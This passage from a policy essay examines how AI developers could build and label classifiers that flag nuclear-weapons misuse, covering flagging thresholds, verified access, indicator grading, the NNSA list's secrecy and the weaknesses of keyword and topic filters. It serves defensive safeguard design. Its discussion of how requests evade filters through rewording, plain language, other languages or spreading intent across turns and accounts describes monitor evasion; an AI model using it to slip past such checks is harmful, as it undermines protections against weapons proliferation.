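Warren also wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Since the article's usefulness depended on who read it, Warren judged it by the reader who could do the most with it.

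The law he applied defined restricted data mainly by subject. The definition was broad enough to include the use of nuclear material to produce energy, unless the government had declassified the information. But disclosing restricted data was an offence only if the person had reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

The order did not keep the information secret for long. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right.

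These episodes suggest that a developer's labelling rule should apply to a whole conversation, because a series of harmless questions can add up to something that none of them contains. They also suggest that the public origin of the facts should count in the user's favour without settling the label. Every textbook assembles public facts, so a rule that treated all assembly as suspicious would flag serious students. The Livermore work was sensitive because the physicists were assembling a weapon design.

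### What each mistake costs

Warren based his decision partly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but later courts could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

A developer faces a similar imbalance. Anthropic describes the two errors as refusing legitimate nuclear engineering coursework and inadvertently assisting bad actors, and the second could be far worse. But Warren's argument goes too far if a developer applies it without estimating probabilities, because a large enough potential disaster would then justify flagging every conversation that contains the word "uranium".

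Some simple arithmetic keeps the argument under control. Let p be the probability that a conversation is concerning, M the cost of missing a concerning one, and F the cost of flagging a benign one. Flagging makes sense when the expected cost of a miss is larger than the expected cost of a false positive:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. The developer should then flag any conversation with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being concerning. If one in a million people who ask how fission works is planning a weapon, flagging a million of these conversations prevents one miss but produces 999,999 false positives, far more than the 10,000 that would offset it. If one in a hundred people who say they want to build a bomb means it, flagging a hundred of these conversations prevents one miss and produces only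 99 false positives.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be difficult to estimate. M is the harm from a nuclear explosion multiplied by the small amount that the model's help adds to its probability, plus the value of any warning the developer lost. The added probability is small because most people who got help would still have no fissile material.

How broad a flagging rule can be depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists several possible responses to misuse, from adding instructions that steer the model's answer to closing an account. A student may never notice that a conversation got a second automatic check, but would certainly notice losing an account in the middle of a dissertation. A developer can therefore use a broad rule if a flag only leads to a closer look, but needs a much narrower one if it leads straight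 to a refusal or a ban.

False positives also affect some users more than others. Students of history or biology will rarely trigger a nuclear rule, but reactor engineers, weapons inspectors and arms control researchers could trigger one every day. Some of these people work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so a clumsy rule would most annoy users who are working toward the goal it was written to serve.

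The nuclear industry has its own reasons to want access. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports a shortage of engineers at a time when AI's demand for power is improving the industry's prospects. Trey Lauderdale, the head of the software company Atomic Canyon, told Axios he saw no way for the industry to meet its goals without generative AI. He has a commercial interest in that claim because he sells generative AI, but the report of a shortage doesn't depend on his word.

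A developer can also reduce false positives by changing the rule instead of improving the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. The company doesn't say how much of the 60% came from that change. A developer that reports a lower error rate should also publish any change to the rule, or readers will attribute too much of the improvement to the classifier.

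### A rule that labellers could use

A workable rule for nuclear conversations has to combine purpose and content, since each catches people the other misses. A developer could start from something like this:

- A conversation is concerning if the user states or clearly implies an aim to design, make or obtain a nuclear weapon, however simple the question.
- It is concerning if the user asks for practical help with a task that mainly serves to make a nuclear weapon, whatever reason the user gives.
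- It is benign if the user wants to understand scientific principles, medicine, history, policy or current events, even if the conversation mentions weapons throughout.
- Practical help with work that civilian and military programmes share is benign unless something else in the conversation points to a weapon.

Where these conditions conflict, the ones that make a conversation concerning take priority. The student, the journalist, the analyst and the fuel engineer all count as benign, and the man who wants a weapon counts as concerning. A novelist whose character builds a bomb is also benign, because the aim belongs to the character. If the novelist asks for working instructions, the conversation becomes concerning, because readers don't need them and the fictional setting doesn't make them less useful for building a weapon.

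The phrase "mainly serves to make a nuclear weapon" is the weak point. A company's staff can recognize obvious cases, but only people who know how weapons programmes work can say which ordinary-looking tasks the phrase covers, so this is where the company most needs the NNSA or someone with similar knowledge. The condition on shared work also means that some weapons work will be missed. An engineer in a secret state programme who behaves exactly like a civilian engineer won't be flagged, and the company can catch that engineer only by flagging civilian engineers too.

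Before building anything, developers can test such a rule by having two people separately label the same invented conversations and compare their answers. If they disagree about the fuel engineer, the rule needs clearer wording, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to label inconsistently. In a related test of its general policies, Anthropic asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism to look for weaknesses by giving its models difficult prompts.

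### Verified access for nuclear professionals

Nothing in the fuel engineer's messages can prove she works where she says she does. A developer could check her employment outside the conversation and then give her more freedom. Verified access of this kind uses evidence about purpose that a classifier can't get from text.

AI companies already adjust safeguards for some users in other fields. Anthropic's usage policy names two programmes through which users can apply for this, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for nuclear work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after reviewing their governance, biosafety and security. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Nuclear engineers could presumably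 have the same problem.

The nuclear industry has its own assistant with restricted access, Atomic Canyon's NIVA, which answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and operating records. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, it is available to commercial plants that belong to the industry organizations that helped develop it. Membership therefore serves as an identity check. Nuclear plants are also easier to verify than most employers because regulators already license them.

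One objection concerns privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* warns that, depending on the method, Anthropic could store a scan of a user's government identity document, a photo or video, and a digital template of their face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. A user might reasonably hesitate to hand this over to ask about reactor cooling, especially if it linked their name to a record of nuclear questions. The policy Techzine describes covers consumers but not business customers, so a power company's engineers might avoid the problem, but a student could not.

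Verification also establishes who someone is, but not what they intend. A state quietly preparing for weapons employs real engineers at licensed plants, who would pass any credential check. Someone could also misuse a colleague's account. If verified users got both a more permissive model and less monitoring, the developer would have removed two safeguards for the people best able to use dangerous help. Relaxing only one would be safer. For example, the fuel engineer could get detailed answers about civilian fuel while the classifier still monitored the conversations and the model still refused to help with weapon design.

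Unverified users could end up worse off, too. Once professionals can get access through verification, a developer may tighten the rule for everyone else. This would hurt undergraduates, independent researchers and people in countries whose institutions the developer doesn't recognize. Most of them have no employer to vouch for them, even though their questions are usually more basic than an engineer's.

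How much a verification programme for nuclear engineers and students would help depends on what the safeguards do. Anthropic has published nothing showing that its nuclear classifier blocks anyone, so verification would not unblock much. It could still stop Claude from refusing legitimate engineering work and give the people who review flagged conversations a reason to believe the engineer. The developer may not need identity documents for this. A university could confirm that an account belongs to its reactor physics course, and the developer could weigh that with the other evidence when a student's homework sets off the classifier.

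## Compiling the indicators

A labelling rule lets a person judge a finished conversation as concerning or benign. An indicator list breaks that judgement into smaller observations, such as a stated wish to build a weapon or a request for practical help with a task that mainly serves to make one. To compile the list, a developer collects candidate indicators, rewords each as something visible in text, and estimates how well it separates concerning conversations from benign ones. The developer then notes which benign conversations also contain each indicator, asks experts to check the list, and records every change.

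Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has explained how the agency compiled its list, apart from the role of red teaming. A developer starting now has to borrow methods from people who look for secret weapons programmes by other means.

### Where candidates come from

Red teaming is the source closest to the actual problem. Testers who spend months trying to get weapons help from a model learn how people might phrase such requests, where the model is useful, and what a user would ask next. But the testers are experts playing a role, and a real novice may write quite differently. Khlaaf also objects that tests on a model without nuclear secrets may not lead to the right indicators.

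Developers can draw indicators from export control lists, which governments publish to show which goods, materials and technologies companies may not export without a licence. Many exporting countries coordinate their lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has one list for items made specially for nuclear use and another for dual-use items. Specialists write and update these lists, so a developer can rely on their judgement about which items matter. However, they write them for people who inspect shipments. Someone who asks a model about a listed machine may work in a factory that has nothing to do with nuclear energy, so interest in a listed item is weak evidence. A request for help getting the item illegally would be much stronger evidence.

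A third source is the Physical Model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. This set of documents describes the processes a state could use to turn raw material into weapons-usable material and lists indicators for each process. The indicators include equipment, materials, research and training, and traces in the environment. A conversation contains no environmental traces, but research and training often leave signs in text.

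The IAEA's method is more useful to an AI developer than its individual indicators. Its analysts start with a process and ask what observable signs it would leave. A developer can likewise ask what a request for each kind of help in its threat model would look like. The IAEA's Physical Model stops at weapon-usable material, so the developer needs weapons specialists to help compile indicators for the stage where that material is turned into a weapon.

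Some candidate indicators require no weapons knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear security experts at the workshops considered two outcomes most severe: the theft of material usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases radiation. They thought AI might help attackers combine scattered public information about a facility, plan an attack, or deceive its staff. A developer could turn each of these uses into an indicator. Theft of weapons material fits a list about weapons development, but sabotage is a different threat and probably needs its own list.

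### Writing candidates as observable features

A good indicator describes something that two labellers, working separately, would agree is present in or absent from a transcript. "Malicious intent" is a poor indicator because nobody can point to it in the text. The examples below are invented, are no more detailed than published usage policies, and do not come from the NNSA's list.

| Candidate | Wording that a labeller can check | Benign look-alike |
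|---|---|---|
| Wants a weapon | The user expresses, as their own aim, a wish to make or obtain a nuclear weapon | A novelist writing a villain's lines |
| Needs practical help | The user asks for working instructions for a task that mainly serves to make a weapon | A historian asking what a past programme did |
| Is hiding something | The user asks for help concealing their own nuclear work from inspectors | A researcher studying how Iraq hid its programme |
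| Is making progress | Over several conversations, the user moves from principles to practical weapons tasks | A student working through a reactor course |

Developers can use the look-alikes to improve the wording. The novelist is a reason to add "as their own aim" to the indicator about wanting a weapon, and the researcher is a reason to add "their own nuclear work" to the one about concealment. If no wording excludes a look-alike, the developer should list that look-alike next to the indicator, so that people building and testing the classifier know where to expect mistakes.

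The indicator about progress is the hardest to apply because a labeller has to read several conversations and decide whether they belong to the same ongoing work. It is also the closest to the long, multi-step help that Anthropic worried about, so a developer shouldn't drop it just because the others are easier to apply.

Analysts of state programmes face a similar problem, since a reactor or a fuel plant can be exactly what the government says it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a foreign policy research institute, proposed a framework for comparing a programme's activities, equipment, materials and patterns of behaviour with its stated purpose. Analysts using the framework also look for what is missing. For example, if a state says it is preparing fuel for power stations but plans no power stations, their absence needs explaining.

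A missing detail is weaker evidence in a conversation, because users leave out most of what they are doing. Still, if a user says their project is civilian but repeatedly turns down help with the parts only a civilian project would need, a labeller could reasonably count that against the claim.

Carnegie also wanted its framework to be neutral between countries, so that a state's identity would not bias the analysis. An indicator list should likewise leave out a user's language and nationality. Otherwise, two students could send the same homework question and only one would be flagged. Some countries may be more likely than others to run a weapons programme, but almost no users from any country are working on one.

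### How much one indicator changes the odds

An indicator is useful if it appears much more often in concerning conversations than in benign ones. The comparison is easiest with odds. If there is one concerning conversation for every 10,000 benign ones, the odds are 1 to 10,000. A rule of probability called Bayes' theorem gives the odds after someone finds a feature:

odds after = odds before × (share of concerning conversations with the feature ÷ share of benign conversations with it)

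The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 90% of concerning nuclear conversations contain detailed technical questions, as do 20% of benign ones, because engineers and students ask them too. Suppose 30% of concerning conversations contain words expressing a wish for a nuclear weapon, compared with 0.01% of benign ones, where the words appear mostly in fiction. The table applies both features to 1,000 concerning conversations and 10 million benign ones.

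| | Detailed technical questions | Words expressing a wish for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 90% ÷ 20% = 4.5 | 30% ÷ 0.01% = 3,000 |
| Concerning conversations found | 900 | 300 |
| Concerning conversations missed | 100 | 700 |
| Benign conversations caught too | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Odds after finding the feature | About 1 to 2,200 | 3 to 10 |
| Probability of being concerning | About 0.045% | About 23% |

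Nearly all concerning conversations contain technical questions, but a conversation that contains them is still almost certainly benign. Anyone who studies only concerning conversations will miss this and think technical questions are a good indicator. An automatic second check might be able to handle 2 million conversations with technical questions, but a team of human reviewers could not.

Words expressing a wish for a weapon are far better evidence. Reviewers who read the 1,300 conversations containing them would find that nearly a quarter are concerning, but they would miss the other 700 concerning conversations, in which users didn't use such words. A list of only these indicators would have good precision but a poor detection rate, so a developer needs many of them, covering different kinds of weapons work.

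The absence of a feature is also informative. If a conversation has no detailed technical questions, the odds that it is concerning fall by a factor of eight, to 1 to 80,000, because 10% of concerning conversations lack such questions, compared with 80% of benign ones. The absence of a stated wish for a weapon lowers the odds only to about 1 to 14,000. The common feature is therefore more useful for ruling conversations out, although the rare one is better for picking them out.

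A developer can estimate how often a feature appears in benign conversations by sampling ordinary traffic, almost all of which is benign. Estimating how often it appears in concerning conversations is harder, because the developer has few or no confirmed cases of weapons work to count and must rely on experts or invented examples.

Developers can measure the share of benign conversations that contain a feature, and this is often the share where a mistake matters most. Suppose experts guessed that 30% of concerning conversations contain a wish for a weapon, but the true figure is 60%. The probability that a conversation containing such a wish is concerning would then be about 38% instead of 23%, which changes little in practice. But if the wish appears in 0.1% of benign conversations instead of 0.01%, perhaps because role-playing games are more popular than expected, the probability drops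 from 23% to 3%. Measuring such a small share takes a large sample, because a feature with a true rate of 0.01% would appear only about once in 10,000 benign conversations.

### Grading indicators by strength

Experts who can't give percentages can usually still sort indicators into a few groups. The IAEA's Physical Model, for example, grades each indicator as strong, medium or weak.

Published descriptions use the same three grades, strong, medium and weak, but define them differently. In one version, a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for a particular nuclear activity, so neither occurs without the other. A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak indicator is neither, though it may have some connection with the activity. Another version grades indicators by how specific they are to a process, so a sign that could come from many industries is weak and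 one that almost always comes from the process is strong.

The difference matters for a language model. Under the version based on necessity, detailed technical questions are close to a medium indicator, because most weapons work would involve them but so would many other activities. A stated wish for a weapon is nearly sufficient but far from necessary, because most people with such a plan wouldn't announce it, and that version has no grade for such an indicator. Under the version based on specificity, it would be a strong indicator, which is what a developer wants.

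A developer could therefore give each indicator two grades, one for how common it is in concerning conversations and one for how rare it is in benign ones. These are rough substitutes for the two percentages in the likelihood ratio. Almost nothing in a conversation is strictly necessary or sufficient, so the highest grades should mean "nearly always present in concerning conversations" and "almost never present in benign ones."

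Even rough grades let a developer keep weak indicators without letting any of them flag a conversation alone. Without grades, the compilers would have to either leave out interest in dual-use equipment, and lose some information, or give it the same weight as a request for weapon-making instructions. Grades also reveal disagreements between experts. If one expert calls an indicator strong and another calls it weak, one of them has probably thought of a harmless kind of conversation that also fits the indicator and that the other missed.

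IAEA analysts study one state at a time and use the indicators to organize and compare information from inspection reports, satellite images and trade records. A company's chat classifier may have only a few messages from a stranger. An indicator that the IAEA grades as strong could be weak in a conversation, because naming a piece of equipment is very little evidence of owning it. A developer can copy the IAEA's grading system but has to regrade the indicators for text.

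### Why indicators that occur together cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two indicators gives the correct combined ratio only if the indicators are independent within each group. This means that finding one indicator in a benign conversation doesn't change the probability of finding the other, and the same is true for concerning conversations. Indicators of weapons work are often not independent in this sense.

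Suppose a plan to hide nuclear work from inspectors and a plan to get nuclear material illegally each appear in 30% of concerning conversations and 0.1% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 300 for each. Multiplying the two ratios gives 90,000, which would raise the odds that a conversation is concerning from 1 to 10,000 to 9 to 1, a 90% probability.

But both plans also appear in thrillers. Suppose half the benign conversations with one plan also contain the other, because the same novelists use both in their plots, and half the concerning ones do too. The pair then appears in 15% of concerning conversations and 0.05% of benign ones. The ratio is still 300, and the true probability that a conversation with both plans is concerning is about 3%. The second plan adds no evidence because, among conversations that contain the first, it is equally common in both groups.

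Multiplying two indicators' ratios can also underestimate the ratio for the pair. Suppose two engineering topics each appear in 5% of concerning conversations and 5% of benign ones, so neither topic alone helps a labeller distinguish them. If few civilian jobs require both, the topics might appear together in 4% of concerning conversations but only 0.01% of benign ones. The pair would have a ratio of 400, but multiplying would give 1. Carnegie's framework allows for this by assessing the elements of a state's programme both individually and collectively, since some combinations should increase concern and others reduce it.

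The compilers can deal with overlap by grouping indicators that tend to share a cause and counting only the strongest in each group. A revealing combination of indicators needs its own entry. The compilers can't write an entry for every pair, since a list of 50 indicators has 1,225 pairs, so experts will have to choose the combinations that matter. A classifier run on the whole conversation may detect some of the rest.

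### Expert review and the record of changes

People who know weapons programmes can find missing indicators and correct the grades. They may be less good at spotting look-alikes, because they don't work with reactor operators, hospital physicists or historians every day. A developer should therefore also ask some people from those fields to review the list, or at least its less sensitive parts. A reactor engineer could probably identify within minutes which indicators also describe routine reactor work.

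Reviewers should write down their grades before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't settle every question. They should also treat the grades with caution. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's field, analysts who map a state's possible routes to weapons material also estimate how long each would take, and those estimates can be very uncertain and biased. Grading signs in a chat is a newer task, with less history to check it against.

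Anthropic seems to want experts to do more of this work directly. In the job advertisement *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, it asks for someone to build tools that let nuclear security experts "quickly develop and deploy new detection evaluations", and to develop classifiers that separate civilian nuclear programmes from weapons development. An expert who can add an indicator and immediately see which test conversations it catches will soon fix or remove a badly worded one. However, the advertisement doesn't show whether Anthropic has built these tools or classifiers.

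Each indicator should have a number, version, date, source, grades, known look-alikes and the reason for including it. If a war leads to many benign conversations that trigger an indicator, whoever maintains the list may want to narrow its wording. Without the reason, they can't tell whether the change would remove only false positives or also the conversations the indicator was meant to catch.

Indicator lists also become outdated. The IAEA drafted the Physical Model in the late 1990s and made only limited revisions in the late 2000s, although the way its inspectors evaluate states changed considerably afterwards. Language models and the ways people use them change much faster than nuclear plants, so a developer should set a review date for every indicator. The developer should also keep retired indicators on file, or someone may later propose one that has already failed.

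For nuclear weapons, the government might be able to tell a company what to look for but not why, because the reason reveals which step of weapons work is difficult or important. The company's record would then lack the reason, and its staff could apply the indicator but not sensibly revise it. The government could keep the full reason in its own records under the same number, so that the company at least knows what to ask about.

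### Restricted Data and the secrecy of the list

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law behind the Livermore and *Progressive* episodes, creates a category of secret called Restricted Data. It covers all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is classified from the start, whereas most other government secrets become classified when an official decides they should be.

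A company that tried to write a complete indicator list alone would not know which ordinary-looking tasks matter most to a weapons programme, because much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. If its staff worked this out themselves, perhaps by pushing their own model to solve weapons problems, the government could regard their notes as Restricted Data too, and the company would then have nuclear secrets on computers that were never approved for them. The *Progressive* case ended without a higher court's decision, so it is still legally uncertain whether the government may restrict ideas that private citizens develop without secret sources, and few companies would want to test the question in court.

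Approved computers are scarce even inside the government. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the NNSA has announced its first authorized cloud environment for "secret and restricted data", built with Amazon Web Services. A spokesperson called such data unique to the agency's mission.

The NNSA's list avoids the problem because it is "controlled but not classified", as Anthropic told WIRED in October 2025. The US government has several categories of restricted but unclassified information, and Anthropic has not specified which one applies. Because the list is unclassified, engineers without security clearances could read the indicators and build a classifier from them on the company's own systems. Because it is controlled, Anthropic can't freely publish it.

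Making the list shareable may have left gaps in it. If including an indicator would itself reveal a secret, the NNSA had to leave it out or describe it more vaguely, and vaguer indicators catch more benign conversations. Outsiders can't tell how much this weakened the list, and Anthropic's staff may not know either.

A developer without government help can still write part of an indicator list. When OpenAI tested o1, an early reasoning model, it used only unclassified information and recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics to question a version that had no safety training. Such experts could also propose and grade indicators, though any who had held a clearance would have to leave out the classified information they knew.

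The Frontier Model Forum chose to work on nuclear theft and sabotage partly because experts at its workshops warned that progress on weapons risks was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. By concentrating on the security of materials and facilities, the Forum could avoid most of that difficulty, though it found that details of how facilities protect themselves are also often sensitive or classified.

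These routes give a developer a list with known gaps, which is much better than no list. The list would catch stated wishes for a weapon, obvious requests for help making one, and attempts to steal material. It would probably miss tasks that look ordinary to anyone but a weapons designer.

### What sharing a secret list gains and risks

The case for sharing the NNSA's list with other developers is strong. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models in an afternoon, so a detector at one company doesn't stop them from using another company's model. Few people know enough to write the indicators, so it makes little sense for each company to ask them for a separate list. Small developers would gain the most because they could never arrange a year of classified testing.

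But sharing a list also spreads its mistakes. If five companies build classifiers from the same list, all five classifiers will probably miss whatever it omits, whereas five separate lists would have different gaps. People might even mistake agreement among the five classifiers for evidence that the shared list is good.

Each additional holder also makes a leak more likely. If every company has a 2% chance of leaking the list in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is 2% with one company, almost 10% with five, and about 33% with 20. A leaked list would show people what a monitor looks for and might also show which tasks the government considers important.

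Keeping the list secret has a drawback even if nothing leaks, because outsiders can't check it. Arms control researchers can't complain that an indicator describes their job, and independent physicists can't point out that the list misses an obvious route to a weapon. Most flagged users will never know which indicator their conversation matched. The NNSA and Anthropic both reviewed the classifier's results, but both have an interest in the project's success.

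Much of this scrutiny would be possible without publishing the indicators. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. It omits company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. A developer could share information about an indicator list in the same way, without helping anyone build a weapon. It could publish the number of indicators, their broad categories, how many have each grade, and who reviewed them and when. It could also let a few outside specialists with clearances read the whole list and publish their overall judgement.

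Anthropic's published account of the NNSA's list covers the purpose of the indicators and the benign subjects they should not flag, but not how many indicators there are, whether they are graded, or how often they are revised. Keeping the indicators themselves secret is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why these facts need to be secret too.

### Whether other developers use the list

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, where its partners, according to Axios, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wrote that it was making "these resources" available so that other leading companies could build similar safeguards, but did not specify whether they included the list, the classifier or only a description of the method. Since Anthropic also described other developers working "in partnership with NNSA", a company that wants the indicators may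 have to ask the agency.

Anthropic described the gap between a national security agency and a private company as the most challenging part of the project. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, which may be true of the software. A second developer would start with a finished list and a tested method, which should save it months, but it would still need the NNSA's trust and a way to check its own results.

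Five months after the announcement, the Forum's research update mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account as an example. It did not report that any other member had built one, but it concerns civilian nuclear security rather than weapons development, so it isn't the most likely place for such news. It proposes shared threat models and tests as future work, which suggests that the members were still at an early stage in January 2026.

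On the public evidence, OpenAI has closer ties to the nuclear weapons laboratories than any developer except Anthropic. Under its partnership with the national laboratories, OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review uses of its models and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* reported that OpenAI also expected the work to lead to wider collaborations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In August 2025, a week after Anthropic announced its classifier, the NNSA (2025) reported that its Los Alamos laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified supercomputer. OpenAI later signed a memorandum with the Energy Department that sets up a framework for sharing information.

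These agreements mostly concern scientists using OpenAI's models for research. A laboratory can run a model on a secret network without advising its developer about suspicious conversations on the public version. The agreements could easily lead to a shared indicator list, since they involve the cleared staff and channel for information that a developer would need, but OpenAI has not announced a classifier built from the NNSA's indicators.

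Google also treats nuclear information as a possible source of severe harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes such information in one of the framework's four risk areas. This is not evidence that Google has the NNSA's list.

No public evidence has been found that OpenAI or Google adopted Anthropic's method or received the NNSA's indicators. It remains unclear whether Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or xAI did either. A company could use the list without disclosing it, and the NNSA might prefer that. Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint for any developer, but more than a year later its own classifier is the only one publicly confirmed to follow it.

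### The 2026 dispute and the work with the NNSA

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put the partnership in doubt before any second company had publicly joined it. Salem reported that President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave federal agencies six months to phase out the company's technology. In early March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic and its products a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) called the move unprecedented and said it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

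The order affected laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Claude as available across Lawrence Livermore, an NNSA weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. Anthropic has not said whether Livermore was among the laboratories that helped develop the classifier.

Such an order would affect red teaming more than the indicator list. NNSA staff can't test Claude without using it, so a strict reading of the order would stop the tests. They could still write new indicators or check labels on a set of prompts without using any of Anthropic's products.

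Some cooperation between Anthropic and the government on national security survived February's order, even while the administration was restricting some of Anthropic's models. In June, a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test its Mythos model, which found weaknesses in classified computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. That work concerned cybersecurity, and the report does not mention the NNSA.

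It is unknown whether the dispute affected the nuclear work. The latest public statement found from the NNSA is from March and concerns the Energy Department's review. Neither side appears to have announced that the red teaming stopped or continued, or that the NNSA has revised the indicators since 2025.

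## What keyword and topic filters miss and what they wrongly flag

The two simplest programs for applying an indicator list are keyword filters, which search for listed words and phrases, and topic filters, which flag text about a subject whatever the user's purpose. Neither can check most of the indicators in a good list, such as whether a wish for a weapon is the user's own or a fictional character's. But both need little computing power, and a topic filter can be useful as part of a larger system.

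### How the two filters decide

The simplest keyword filter flags any conversation that contains a phrase on its list. A more complex one gives each phrase a weight and flags the conversation if the total passes a threshold, or it requires two words to appear close together. For example, a filter that looks for "build" within ten words of "bomb" would not flag a review that calls a film a bomb, but it would flag someone who asks how long it took to build the first atomic bomb or who wants to build a bomb shelter.

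Keyword filters run almost instantly on an ordinary computer and always give the same result for the same text. A reviewer can see exactly which phrase triggered a flag, and if the filter misses a conversation, the developer can add a phrase the same day. More capable detectors need much more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested trained classifiers that screened both the user's messages and the model's answers for help with chemical weapons. Running them added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model they guarded.

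Only people allowed to see a keyword filter's list can easily audit it. A thorough list of nuclear terms could be sensitive, for much the same reason that the Energy Department withheld the bibliography of the Livermore experiment.

A topic filter uses a model to estimate how likely a text is to be about a given subject, and flags the text if the estimate passes a threshold. The developer can train a small model on labelled examples or give a general language model a written definition of the subject. Sharma and colleagues wrote such a definition to pick out chemistry conversations for one of their tests. It listed ten kinds of chemistry information, including chemical properties, industrial processes and laboratory safety, and excluded passing mentions. A keyword filter with "acid" on its list would flag both a user who asks what to do about acid on a lab coat and one who mentions throwing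 away a lab coat after an acid spill, although only the first is requesting chemistry information.

A topic filter takes more computation than a word search but can take much less than a large model that reasons about what the user wants. It is also harder to audit than a word search. Anyone can read the definition, but a conversation's score of 0.7 can't be traced to a single phrase, so the developer has to check the filter by running it on conversations that people have already labelled.

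### Words with several meanings

Many obvious keywords for nuclear weapons have other uses. Biology students ask about the nuclear membrane, sociologists study the nuclear family, and chemists measure the heat of a reaction with a bomb calorimeter. A filter that flags "nuclear" or "bomb" would flag all of these conversations.

The developer can write exceptions, such as ignoring "nuclear" when it comes before "family". Each exception fixes one mistake, which somebody has to find first. An exception can also exclude conversations it wasn't meant to. For example, a filter that ignores every mention of cells to avoid flagging biology students will also ignore conversations about fuel cells and prison cells.

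Topic filters mostly avoid this problem because they use the surrounding words. A reasonably good language model that reads a whole question about the nuclear membrane wouldn't classify it as being about weapons.

### News, history and policy

Topic filters flag benign conversations about nuclear weapons, such as a pupil's questions about Hiroshima or a voter's questions about a treaty. These flags are false positives even though the filter identifies the subject correctly.

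Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. A history essay about the Manhattan Project might score 0.99 for the topic of nuclear weapons, while a practical question from someone working on a weapon might score 0.6 because it is mostly about metal or electronics. A filter with a rising threshold would miss the question before it stopped flagging the essay.

Sharma and colleagues give examples of harmless questions about chemical weapons, such as whether international law bans them and how civilians can protect themselves. More people will ask similar questions about nuclear weapons when those weapons are in the news, so the number of false positives can jump within a day even if the filter hasn't changed.

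### Concerning requests in ordinary words

A user might ask, "How do we keep the inspectors from noticing what we do in the second building?" Neither a keyword filter nor a topic filter would flag this question, because it doesn't mention anything nuclear. It could come from someone hiding nuclear work or from a restaurant owner worried about a hygiene inspection, and a human reader would need the rest of the conversation to tell which.

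Filters can also miss weapons work that looks like ordinary engineering. A topic filter will probably classify a question about it as engineering. A keyword filter could include engineering terms, but then it would flag ordinary questions from factories, garages and university workshops. People can also reword a request to avoid a filter.

Developers most need to catch plainly worded requests like these, because someone who asks competent practical questions without stating the purpose is probably more dangerous than someone who says they want a bomb.

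### Other languages

A list of English words won't match a question in Korean or Portuguese. Translating the list helps but introduces new ambiguities. The German word for an atomic nucleus, *Kern*, also means a fruit stone and the heart of an argument. In languages such as Finnish, nouns have many endings, so a filter that searches for one exact form of a word will miss most of the others.

A topic filter built on a multilingual model can often recognize a subject in a language for which nobody wrote a keyword list, but it may not work equally well in every language. If the labelled test conversations are all in English, a detection rate of 95% applies only to English. The rate could be 70% in a language that is rare in the model's training data, and the developer wouldn't know. False positive rates can also differ between languages, even if the indicator list doesn't take the user's language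 into account.

### Meaning spread over several turns

A filter that checks each message separately can miss what the messages mean together. For example, a user might ask for help with a novel about a country that secretly wants nuclear weapons, then write after 20 messages, "Actually, the country is real, and I work for its government." That sentence contains no weapons vocabulary, but it changes how the earlier messages should be read.

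OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem in cybersecurity, where users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful.

Running a keyword filter on the whole conversation creates a different problem, because long conversations have more chances to trigger it. Suppose each message in a benign history conversation has a 2% chance of containing a listed phrase, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation of n messages triggers the filter at least once is:

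1 − 0.98ⁿ

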